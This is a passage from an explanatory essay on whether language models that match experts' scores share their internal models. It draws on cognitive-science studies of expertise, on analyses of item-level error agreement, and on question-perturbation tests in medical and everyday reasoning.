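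Avitan and Golan then used one adjusted network in place of the human participants to generate answers. They reset all 20 networks, including that one, to their original state and trained each to predict the answers. If good prediction identifies the right model, the network that generated the answers should predict them best. They used each network as the generator 30 times for each of 18 amounts of data, for a total of 600 simulated comparisons per amount.

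With a few thousand training trials, the right network ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick. With 100,000 trials, which Avitan and Golan consider typical of a small-scale experiment, it ranked first less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million trials, the figure stayed below 80%, and levelled off near 70% when the researchers added ten more networks. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights didn't help.

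The errors were systematic. One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, was often chosen as the best match when another had generated the answers. The networks that needed the most adjustment to fit human judgements tended to be the hardest to identify afterwards, presumably because the adjustment had hidden much of what made them distinctive. Limiting the adjustment made the right network easier to identify, but all the networks then predicted the human judgements less well. With full adjustment, several of them predicted the real judgements almost as well as human disagreement allows, and none was significantly better than all the others.

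These results support the third view only in part. The winning candidate was the right one more than half the time, far more often than a guess among 20 would be. But the simulations always included the right answer among the candidates. In a comparison with real people, the true mechanism is the human mind, which isn't one of the candidates, so the winner may only be the closest of several poor imitations. The study also covers only one visual task, and the exact figures depend on which networks the researchers included.

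The problem is most serious for systems like Centaur, which researchers fitted to human choices. Nobody fitted the models on BrainBench to the neuroscientists' answers, and Avitan and Golan think an unfitted model is unlikely to predict people well by chance. But expert parity is a much weaker match than the one they studied, because it requires only that two groups have similar average scores, while Avitan and Golan's networks had to predict which photograph a person would pick in each trial.

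More data of the same kind would probably not solve the problem, since the success rate had levelled off at the largest amounts tested. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing trials on which the candidates predict different responses. The two-step task already includes such trials, because a player who repeats whatever was rewarded and a player who knows the routes behave differently only after a rocket has flown to the unusual planet.

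## Do experts themselves answer from an internal model?

Inferring a shared internal model from matching answers also assumes that experts answer from such a model. Research on human expertise suggests that they work out some answers from an internal model and recognise others from familiar patterns. A language model that relied on patterns could therefore be doing much the same as experts sometimes do.

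### How physicists sort problems

The best-known evidence for structured expert knowledge comes from Chi, Feltovich and Glaser's *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981). The researchers gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced physics doctoral students, whom they counted as experts, and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Without using pencil or paper, each person sorted the problems by how they would solve them.

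Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but the undergraduates grouped problems that mentioned the same objects, such as blocks on inclined planes, while the doctoral students grouped problems that the same physical law would solve. For example, six of the eight doctoral students paired two problems that had little in common on the surface, because conservation of energy solves both. The doctoral students also took longer over the first sort, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

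Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately, so that two problems about springs might need different laws. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted them entirely by appearance. He put two problems under "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, although they mainly required conservation of momentum. A physics professor's piles matched the researchers' classification on all but one problem. A fourth-year undergraduate sorted partly by law and partly by appearance, with separate piles for force problems with springs and force problems with pulleys. This second experiment is a good test, but it included only four people.

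The undergraduates in the first experiment may not have been typical beginners either. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave a similar task to three introductory classes, and their results contrast with the original ones. Their findings concern beginners, so they don't cast doubt on the original results for experts.

Someone with an internal model of mechanics would naturally sort problems by law, because the laws describe how force, energy and motion depend on one another. But a person could also sort this way by learning which cues go with which law. Chi and colleagues asked two experts to talk about inclined planes, and were able to rewrite much of what the experts said as rules, such as "if the plane is smooth, use conservation of energy". Someone could follow that rule without knowing why it works.

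In a further experiment, two physicists and two novices thought aloud about how to approach each problem. The novices mentioned things stated in the text, such as friction, while the physicists mentioned things they had to infer, such as the absence of outside forces. One of the physicists typically had a first idea of which law to use after reading only a fifth of the problem. On reading that a block falls from a height, she recognized conservation of energy as a candidate. She then used her knowledge of when the law applies to confirm it, checking whether the problem had a clear end point and whether anything would dissipate the energy.

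### Recognition in chess and medicine

The classic evidence for recognition comes from *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973). A master, a strong amateur and a beginner each looked at a chess position for five seconds and tried to rebuild it on an empty board. For positions of about 25 pieces from the middle of real games, the master placed 16 pieces correctly on average, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

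The master could therefore remember several pieces as one unit because he knew many common arrangements, such as a chain of pawns or a king behind its usual defences, not because he had an unusually good memory in general. Remembering particular games hardly helped. In another test he recognised four of nine positions from games he knew, but he rebuilt those only slightly better than the others (83% of pieces against 79%).

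Three players is a very small sample, although the results on real positions agree with earlier work by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot. The finding about random positions needs a small correction, because a 1996 meta-analysis by Gobet and Simon found that experts do slightly better than weaker players even on these, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*. This is apparently because a few familiar patterns survive by chance. If so, the experts' small advantage is further evidence that they rely on recognition.

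Chase and Simon concluded that chess players come to see at a glance what they once worked out slowly and consciously. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their data, because they measured how well players remembered positions, not how they chose moves. De Groot's work helps fill this gap. He found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players, but better ones.

The patterns also contain some of the structure of chess. Pieces that the players put down in quick succession often defended one another. Once the master ran out of pieces he remembered, he often seemed to work out where the rest should stand. So even a five-second memory test may have drawn on both routes.

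Doctors also seem to start from recognition. Chi and colleagues cite research from the 1970s suggesting that expert diagnosticians assign a patient to a general category, which helps them form hypotheses. This resembles the physicist who thought of a law after reading the first phrase, but it doesn't establish how often the first category is also the final diagnosis. A doctor who recognises shingles from the rash could probably explain how the virus travels along a nerve, but she doesn't need that explanation to make the diagnosis, so she would score the same without it on a test that asks only for diagnoses.

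### Formulas that predict experts' judgements

Many expert judgements combine several pieces of information into one verdict. Psychologists found that they could often predict the verdict with a simple weighted sum:

J = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here J is the predicted judgement, each x is a cue, such as a test score, and each b is a weight estimated from the expert's earlier judgements. In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman called such formulas "paramorphic". Dawes (1979) explains in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that Hoffman meant a weighted sum could simulate the experts' judgements even though the experts weren't computing one in their heads.

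The formulas were often more accurate than the experts they imitated. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) set out the conditions under which this should happen. It used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to distinguish psychosis from neurosis using personality test results. Dawes reports that in 26 of the 29 cases, the formula fitted to a psychologist's judgements predicted the actual diagnosis better than the psychologist did. This is probably because a formula applies the same weights every time, while a person's judgement varies with irrelevant circumstances.

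Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the formulas built to imitate them were right 72% of the time. But after a reanalysis corrected for the very lopsided distributions of some financial ratios, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they imitated.

Even crude weights, such as equal ones, can work. Suppose one applicant to a graduate programme has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. To combine the two measures, one first converts each to its distance from the average applicant, in standard deviations. If test scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 100, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 (figures invented for this example), the first applicant gets 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 and the second gets 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, so the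 second ranks higher under equal weights.

Dawes tested an equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the previous college on 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon. The sum correlated at 0.48 with ratings that teaching staff later gave the students, compared with 0.38 for a formula with statistically fitted weights and 0.19 for the admissions committee's ratings. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, too few to rule out that the committee did as well as the formulas. None of the three predicted the later ratings well.

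These results are a useful precedent for the view that matching experts' performance does not show how a system produces its answers. They also indicate that, on tasks of this kind, a system has a high chance of matching experts without sharing their internal model. A weighted sum of test results clearly has no detailed model of mental illness, yet such sums outperformed nearly all of Goldberg's psychologists.

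However, people had already chosen the cues for the formulas and turned them into numbers. Dawes thinks this is where expertise lies, and that experts are much better at finding the right information than at combining it. In one study he describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the coded features did predict survival. The doctors may well have needed an internal model of the disease to know what to look for. A language model that works from an ordinary written description has to find the cues itself, so the success of the formulas is less relevant to it than it first appears.

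### Shared errors in everyday reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, argue that people and language models rely on the same kind of mechanism when they reason about everyday situations. They wrote 433 short questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader must say whether Chicago is now north or south of him. The correct answer is north. Another version replaces Chicago with a painting. They gave the questions to 46 language models and to 142 people recruited online, who each answered 55.

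Someone who worked out the answer from a model of compass directions should find questions about distant things, like cities, as easy as questions about nearby things, like paintings. People were right 64% of the time about distant things and 58% of the time about nearby ones. Other changes had a much larger effect. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. When a stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% correctly said that it would get colder.

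Many language models made mistakes similar to people's. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model from Google, resembled people most. It got 61% of the questions right, compared with 71% for people. Studdiford and Lupyan divided the questions into 22 types and measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer in each. Across types, this preference correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89, but agreement on individual questions of the same type was only moderate. The models that beat people, such as DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), resembled them less because they avoided many common human mistakes.

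To check that people weren't just guessing, the researchers had a second group answer questions and later in the session retake any they had got wrong. Participants' accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60. They also had to justify their second answers in writing, and some defended the wrong answer. This is reasonable evidence against pure guessing, but 0.60 isn't an ordinary test-retest correlation, because people didn't retake the questions they had got right. We therefore can't tell how often they would have changed a right answer. Some participants may also have remembered their first answers. The paper gives the size of this group as 70 in one place and 49 in another.

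The researchers then looked inside the models for the source of the resemblance, concentrating on attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another. For each question they wrote variants that changed an irrelevant detail, such as "painting" to "mountain", and variants that changed the relation and therefore the answer, such as "north" to "south". They copied a head's activations from a variant into the model's processing of the original question to estimate which kind of change the head was more sensitive to. When they switched off the heads most sensitive to irrelevant details, the model's agreement with people dropped quickly. Switching off the heads most sensitive to the relation had less effect than switching off heads at random.

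This intervention suggests that sensitivity to details makes the model's answers resemble people's. But some of the lost resemblance may reflect general damage to the model. The detail-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage could affect every later layer, and the random heads in the comparison weren't matched for layer. Switching off the detail-sensitive heads also reduced the model's accuracy more than switching off the random ones.

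No one examined the people's internal processes directly either. Studdiford and Lupyan have to infer from similar errors that people and language models use the same mechanism, which is much like inferring a shared internal model from matching answers. Their inference is better supported, because two systems are less likely to share peculiar mistakes by accident than to have the same average. But a language model learns from what people write, and could learn from it that compass directions go with cities and not with paintings, without processing the questions as a person does.

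The behavioural result alone weakens Yildirim and Paul's argument from GPT-4's mistake about the sphere and the cube. People also give different answers when only an irrelevant word changes, and presumably they have some internal model of where things are. Studdiford and Lupyan mention a similar case from arithmetic. People who can state the rule for even numbers often mistake 798 for an odd one, so a system can evidently have a rule and fail to use it.

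### Whether this applies to experts

None of these people were answering as experts, and the questions needed no special training. The physics experiments give a reason to doubt that experts would behave the same way in their own subject, because the novices in those experiments relied on irrelevant objects while the experts relied on the underlying law. The online participants may resemble the physics novices.

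Surface details still have some effect on experts. A doctoral student in the second sorting experiment put four problems under a different law than the researchers did, and Chi and colleagues suspect that the wording misled him. The chess master complained about positions that looked "unreasonable" and remembered fewer pieces in them. Experts may therefore reason abstractly about familiar kinds of problems but rely more on surface details as problems get stranger. They may also rely on those details less, if a strange problem prompts them to slow down and think.

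Studdiford and Lupyan point out that people often succeed at abstract reasoning by using diagrams or methods they carry out on paper. They know of no evidence that training in these techniques improves everyday reasoning. A physicist could be excellent at mechanics and still be wrong about the stew. The study can't show how often neuroscientists on BrainBench, for example, used an internal model of the brain. To find out, researchers would have to give both experts and language models pairs of specialist questions that differ only in an irrelevant detail.

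### If experts use both routes

Suppose experts recognise the answers to 80% of the questions on a test and get 90% of those right. They work out the rest from an internal model and get 70% of them right, so their overall score is 86%. A system that does equally well on the first group but guesses between two options on the rest would score 82%. On a test with 200 questions, a difference of four points could easily be due to chance. If the test had only questions that experts have to work out, the experts would score 70% and the system 50%.

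Someone who infers a shared model from matching scores therefore has to identify which questions experts answer from their internal model and show that the system also does well on those. Success on the other questions would show at most that the system and the experts recognise similar patterns. That similarity would be real, and perhaps partly structural if the patterns are like the chess master's, but it would not show that the system shares the experts' internal model.

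Paul allows, with the example of the television remote, that people often have only instrumental knowledge. Critics who grant language models only that kind of knowledge therefore can't simply contrast people who understand with machines that match patterns. Experts may differ from language models because they can fall back on a model when recognition fails, as the physicist could if her first choice of law didn't fit. Studdiford and Lupyan note that people who misplace the painting can also step back and see their mistake. Critics would have to show that language models can't do this, or do it much less. That has probably become harder now that some models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more on the questions that people found difficult, although the length of the text doesn't show what the reasoning contributed.

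People who think that matching performance leaves the mechanism open can now point to at least two human processes that a language model might share, and equal scores don't show which it shares, if either. But the physics experiments also show how to test for the difference. A system that sorts problems by appearance will make mistakes when two problems look alike but need different laws, or look different but need the same one, even if it does well on ordinary textbook problems.

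## Do models and experts find the same questions hard?

Suppose two cardiologists and a language model each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The cardiologists miss nearly the same 20, most of them about rare drug interactions. The language model gets those right but misses 20 about how a leaking valve changes the pressure in the heart. Their scores are the same, but the language model fails on questions that a good internal model of the heart should help with, so it probably isn't using the same internal model as the cardiologists.

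There are more than 10²⁰ ways to get 80 out of 100 questions right, and an average doesn't distinguish between them. Item-level agreement, the degree to which two groups find the same questions easy or hard, is therefore a much more demanding test than equal averages. If a system reaches the experts' score in a different way than they do, there is no particular reason to expect it to miss the same questions.

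### Difficulty on BrainBench

Luo and colleagues ranked the BrainBench pairs by the share of experts who chose correctly and by the size of each model's preference for the real abstract, the same measures as in the reversed-text experiment. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.15 between a model and the experts and 0.75 between two models.

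This comparison exaggerates the contrast between the models and the experts, so it is weaker evidence that they work differently than it looks. Each of the experts' difficulty scores rests on only about five answers. If experts had a 60% chance of being right about some pair, all five would be right 8% of the time, and two or fewer would be right 32% of the time. Luck therefore has a large effect on the experts' ranking, and even a model that found exactly the same pairs hard would not have correlated perfectly with that ranking.

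A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without this noise:

true correlation ≈ observed correlation / √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in the experts' scores that reflects real differences between pairs. If μ is the experts' average accuracy, n the number of answers per pair, and σ the standard deviation of the experts' true accuracy from one pair to the next, then:

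reliability = σ² / [σ² + (μ(1 − μ) − σ²)/n]

Here μ is 0.634 and n is about 5, but σ has to be assumed. If σ is 0.15, reliability is about 0.35, and correcting for it raises the correlation from 0.15 to about 0.25. If σ is 0.25, the pairs differ more and luck matters less, so reliability is about 0.65 and the corrected correlation is about 0.19. These figures are approximate, partly because the formula was designed for ordinary correlations, not rankings.

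Noise alone could reduce a true correlation of 0.75 to 0.15 only if reliability were 0.04. The experts' true accuracy would then vary by only about four percentage points from pair to pair. That is hard to believe, because the abstracts come from five subfields and were altered in very different ways. The small number of answers therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

The way Luo and colleagues measured difficulty may also partly explain why the models agreed more with each other than with the experts. They used accuracy for the experts and perplexity differences for the models, so only the comparison between models used a single measure. An alteration that changes several words will probably shift perplexity more than one that changes a single word, whatever the model has learned about brains. This would make the models' rankings more alike. Some of the 15 models were also conversational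 versions of others, which would have the same effect. Scoring everyone's answers as right or wrong would be fairer and would probably lower the correlation between models.

The most useful comparison would be between two groups of experts. A second group that also gave five answers per pair would correlate with the first at about 0.35 if σ is 0.15, and at about 0.65 if σ is 0.25. The models' correlation of 0.15 is well below both. The article's main text doesn't report how well experts agree, but their answers are public, so anyone could estimate this by splitting the answers into two groups.

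### Medical questions with hundreds of answers each

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had far more human answers to work with. They used 667 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, each of which over 300 medical students had answered. They gave the same questions to 21 language models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5, and estimated how hard each question was for the models with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

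P(model m answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − βᵢ)))

Here θₘ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of being right, and if its ability is two points higher, the chance is 88%. Since every model answered every question, ranking the questions by difficulty is the same as ranking them by how many models got them wrong.

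The models' ranking correlated with the students' at 0.134. The correlation was 0.386 on mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, and about 0.3 on two reading tests.

Noise in the human scores can't explain the low medical figure, but a ceiling effect explains some of it. At least 90% of the models got the right answer on about three quarters of the medical questions, which left little difference in difficulty to rank. Even so, the questions that students found hard seem to have been only slightly harder for the models. That share was 70% among the third of questions that students found hardest, which implies about 78% among the rest. The students also weren't yet experts, and may have missed some questions because they hadn't studied the topic yet, which is unlikely to hold back a model trained on the textbooks.

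A model can also have some idea of what people find hard without finding it hard itself. When the researchers showed GPT-5 the medical questions with their answers and asked it to predict how hard they were, its predictions correlated with the students' results at 0.36, the highest of any model. But when they told it to answer as a weak student, its accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 93.9%.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared models' results with several human-based measures of difficulty, including experts' ratings. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, it found mostly no correlation or a negative one. This is weaker evidence than the students' results, because an expert's rating of a question may be a poor predictor of how often experts get it wrong.

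### Error consistency

Error consistency measures how much two test-takers get the same questions right and wrong, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracies alone. It needs only one answer per question from each of them, whereas a difficulty score needs many people's answers to each question. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* to compare people with image-recognition networks, adapting Cohen's kappa, an older measure of how well two raters agree.

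Two test-takers agree on a question, in this sense, if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of questions on which they should agree is:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa then measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

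On BrainBench, models averaged 0.814 and experts 0.634. If their errors were unrelated, a model and an expert with these scores would both be right on about 52% of the pairs and both wrong on about 7%, so they would agree on 58%. If they agreed on 62% (an invented figure), kappa would be about 0.09. Kappa couldn't reach 1, because the model is right more often than the expert. Its maximum would be about 0.57, if the model made mistakes only where the expert did and they agreed on 82% of the pairs.

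In one of Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, people and networks identified objects in 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Kappa averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. These networks are old and their task was visual, so the numbers don't apply to language models. But on BrainBench, too, the machines resemble one another much more than they resemble people.

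Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to use the same strategy. They aren't sufficient because two sorting programs can always return the same list by different steps. The claim that they are necessary needs some qualification, since people who use the same strategy can still make different slips.

Experts may agree with one another only a little more than chance. If their true accuracy varied across BrainBench questions with a standard deviation of 0.15, two equally good experts would agree on about 58% of the questions, compared with 54% by chance, and their kappa would be about 0.10. A model whose kappa with an expert was 0.09 would then agree with that expert almost as well as another expert would. With a standard deviation of 0.25, two experts' kappa would be about 0.27, and 0.09 would look low. A low kappa between models and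 experts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the kappa between experts.

### Combining experts with models

If models and experts make different mistakes, a team of both can do better than either. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez and colleagues tested this on BrainBench's second set of 100 pairs, which GPT-4 had altered, using 503 expert answers and three sizes of Llama 2. They chose this set and these fairly weak models because a team gains little if one member is much better than the others.

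To combine an expert with a model, they used a weighted sum:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b_H x_H + b_M x_M)))

Here p is the probability that the first abstract is the real one. Each x is a team member's confidence, positive if they chose the first abstract and negative if they chose the second. The weights b are estimated from other pairs, and a more reliable team member gets a larger weight. Suppose b₀ is 0, the expert's weight is 1 and the model's is 2. If the expert chooses the first abstract with a confidence of 0.9 and the model chooses the second with a confidence of 0.2, the sum is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so p is about 0.62 and the team follows the expert. If the model's confidence were 0.6, the sum would be −0.3 and the team would follow the model.

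Adding an expert improved every team of one or more models, even though the experts were less accurate on average. An expert was also a better partner for a model than a second model. But the benefit depended on using each member's confidence. With choices alone, teams with an expert were no longer reliably better than teams without one.

The gain shows that the experts' answers contained useful information that the models' answers lacked, but not that the experts had a different internal model. Two thermometers of the same make also give a better reading together than either alone if their errors are independent. The comparison with a second version of Llama 2 is also a weak test, because models of the same family presumably share many of their errors.

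### Bioinformatics questions that both find hard

The problems that were hard for people and for models matched more clearly in the Rosalind practice set that Rajesh and colleagues used. GPT-5.2 solved all 20 problems that users found easiest, where users' average success rate was 82%, but only 13 of the 20 they found hardest, where it was 41%. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

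The same tendency appears across the whole set. On average, 64% of users solved the problems that GPT-5.2 got right, compared with 53% for those it got wrong. For the other models, the difference was between one and eight percentage points. GPT-5.2, the strongest model, therefore had the pattern of success most like people's. We would expect the opposite if models became less like people as they improved.

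The article calls for some caution because it also says that all the models failed four of the 20 easiest problems, which can't be true if GPT-5.2 solved every one. Rosalind's users also choose which problems to attempt, and not all of them are experts, so their success rates are an imperfect measure of difficulty.

The most attempted problems may also have the most solutions online. All the models solved eight of the 20 most attempted problems, but only one of the 20 least attempted. Users also did better on the popular problems (64% against 52%). Models and people might therefore succeed on the same problems because both have seen more material about them, even if they don't represent the biology in the same way.

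### Similar mistakes on different puzzles

Two systems can fail on different questions and still go wrong in similar ways. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for such similarities in answers to ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. They used wrong answers from many people recruited online and from two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the second run at three levels of reasoning effort.

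For each wrong answer, the researchers took a correct program for the puzzle and had another language model change a few lines. They ran the changed program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer to within a couple of cells. They found such a program for about half of people's wrong answers and 51% to 63% of the models'. Each program they kept is a guess at the mistaken rule the solver followed. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to colour the least common shape red. The most frequent wrong answer matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

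People and models made broadly similar mistakes. Both tended to follow rules simpler than the correct one, and some of these rules fitted only part of the evidence. The most common mistake for both was to base the rule on the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape. This mistake made up 45% of people's errors that the programs could reproduce, and between 43% and 64% of the models'.

However, people and the models tended to make these mistakes on different puzzles. Success rates per puzzle correlated at 0.30 to 0.34 between people and the models, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 among the models. The correlations among the models were higher partly because three of the four systems were the same model at different levels of effort.

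LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell whether a person or a model had made an error, using counts of the operations in the matching programs. Given a human error and a model error on the same puzzle, the classifiers could tell which was which 65% to 69% of the time. For the two systems that were more accurate than people, the figure was 57% to 63%, which was not reliably better than chance. This may mean that the errors were alike, or that counting operations is too crude to separate them. Several programs could also reproduce the same wrong answer, so the method can't establish which rule the solver used.

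The puzzles don't require specialist knowledge, but the distinction matters for experts too. A language model and a neuroscientist might both settle too early on a simple explanation that fits some of the evidence. They would then be reasoning in a similar way, but could still have very different internal models of the brain.

### What high and low agreement would show

A language model and an expert may find the same questions hard only because those questions require more steps or rarer facts, just as almost anyone finds 17 × 24 harder than 2 × 3. Agreement on a particular wrong answer is more informative, unless that answer is an obvious trap. If two cardiologists and a language model all make the same unusual mistake about a leaking valve, a natural explanation is that their internal models of the heart share a flaw.

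Another possibility is that the model and the experts learned the mistake from the same source. If a textbook gives the wrong dose of a drug, a doctor who understands how the drug works and a model that has only memorised the sentence will both repeat the error.

The errors that models share suggest this is a serious possibility, since models learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed results from HELM, a public collection of tests. When two models of typical accuracy from different companies both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random errors on a four-option question would match only a third of the time. The figure was higher for more accurate models, perhaps because the questions they still miss often have one especially tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

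*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar overlap in a small exploratory analysis of 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also come from different companies, both missed 14 of the questions. They chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, about twice as many as expected from the options each tended to choose.

The same explanation could apply to agreement between models and people. Studdiford and Lupyan found that in 15 of 22 conditions testing everyday reasoning, their most human-like model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. The model may have picked up some human mistakes from text that people wrote. Researchers could reduce this problem by looking for errors that experts make when they reason but that seldom appear in published text because editors and reviewers usually catch them.

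Low agreement about which questions are hard counts against a shared internal model only if experts agree with each other much more than they agree with the language model. Even then, the language model and the experts could share an internal model but remember different facts. Two neuroscientists with the same understanding of memory may know different papers, and so fail on different pairs of abstracts. A language model that has read far more than either would differ from both, and fatigue wouldn't cause any of its errors.

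The low correlations on BrainBench are therefore moderate evidence against the claim that the models represent the brain as neuroscientists do, but almost no evidence against the weaker claim that they have some internal model of it. A system with a more accurate model of the brain than the experts would also correctly answer many of the pairs they get wrong, and its remaining errors would be unlikely to fall on the same pairs as theirs.

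## Does the match hold when the questions are changed?

The caretaker who has memorised answers about a building and the person with its floor plan give the same answers until builders wall up a door. Researchers can similarly test language models by changing questions that the models answer well. If a change leaves the structure of the domain intact, such as calling a ball a sphere, a system with an internal model should give the same answer. If a change alters something the answer depends on, the answer should change to match. A system that relies on surface patterns may pass either check when the new question resembles its training data, but it shouldn't do so reliably.

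Matching experts on changed questions is better evidence for an internal model than an ordinary score, because a system without an internal model is less likely to do it. A failure to match is harder to interpret, because a system can have an internal model and not use it for an oddly worded question, and some changes make a question harder for everyone.

### Minimal pairs

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, built a test of everyday knowledge that includes both kinds of change. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali and he turns left, which puts the piano on his right. If he turns right instead, the piano is on his left. A system has to match each context, C₁ or C₂, with its conclusion, T₁ or T₂:

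P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

Each conclusion is right after one context and wrong after the other, so knowing which conclusion is more common in ordinary text doesn't help. The researchers also made five versions of the test with different names and objects, which shouldn't affect the answers.

The best of 20 openly available models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored 80%, compared with 95% for people and 50% for guessing. The models did worst on spatial relations, where they averaged 62% and people scored 96%. Changing the names and objects moved the scores of two of the smaller models by seven percentage points, compared with two points for people. Across the parts of the test, the results of a crude program that only added up numerical representations of the words predicted the language models' results but not people's. The models therefore seem to have relied partly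 on which words go together.

Swapping the objects in a question can sometimes change the correct answer, though. It would be odd for Chao not to see a cooler inside a car, because a cooler is large and cars have windows, but it wouldn't be odd for Chao to miss a small object in a closed container. A model that changes its answer when the objects change may occasionally be right.

These items need no expertise. In the closest BrainBench check, researchers swapped in sentences from other abstracts and accuracy fell, but the check wasn't designed to distinguish an internal model from surface patterns.

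### Medical questions without the expected answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice medical test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. Someone who had worked out what the patient needed would notice that it was missing from the list, but someone who had learned to associate certain symptoms with a certain option would have nothing familiar to pick.

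All six models did worse on the changed questions, even though the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. Only DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had been trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini from 65 to 54. The other four lost between 18 and 26 questions, and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, fell from 81% to 43%.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a system that really reasons should score the same on both versions, because the clinical reasoning hasn't changed. But the task has changed slightly. In the original, a test-taker can compare the options and choose the best, even if none seems ideal. In the new version, the test-taker has to decide that every option is wrong, which requires judging how good an answer must be. A doctor might also be reluctant to reject a nearly acceptable treatment. The study didn't test people, so it doesn't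 show how much of the drop is specific to language models.

A useful control would replace a *wrong* option with "None of the other answers". The correct answer would still be on the list, so any drop in score would come from the phrase itself. Without this control, the results are good evidence that the older models' scores depended on seeing the expected option, but weaker evidence about why. DeepSeek-R1 could have a fairly good internal model and still have lost its six questions because it had some trouble with the format.

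### How new evidence shifts a diagnosis

A script concordance test checks whether new information changes a test-taker's judgement when it should. Suppose a patient has chest pain and the doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The test-taker learns that the patient has just got off a twelve-hour flight, and rates how this affects the likelihood of a clot, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). According to *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008), the method is meant for ambiguous situations, and the score reflects agreement with a panel of experienced clinicians.

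The panel's most common answer usually gets full credit, and other answers get credit in proportion to how many members chose them. If five of ten doctors say +1, three say +2 and two say 0, those answers earn 1, 0.6 and 0.4 points.

These tests have an advantage over the changed MedQA questions because many doctors have taken them. In Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues' *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (2009), medical students averaged 51.6, trainee specialists 71.2 and specialists 76.7. Scores rose with experience, so the test apparently measures something people acquire as they become experts.

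McCoy and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, put together 750 such questions from ten medical datasets. They compared four language models with 1,070 students, 193 trainee doctors and 300 senior doctors, each of whom had taken some of the tests. GPT-4o did best with 63.6%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 58.8%, o1-preview with 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 54.4%. The models had done much better on ordinary medical exams. They equalled or beat students on several of the tests but didn't reach the level of senior trainees or senior doctors.

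The scores don't show whether a model changed its judgement in the wrong direction or only by too much. In the example above, a model that always answered +2 when the panel's favourite was +1 would score 60% despite getting every direction right. That model would be more confident than the experts, but it might still connect the same facts to the same diseases. ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* reports McCoy's less favourable conclusion that advanced models often misjudge uncertainty, give too much weight to trivial details and fail to revise their conclusions when information about the patient changes.

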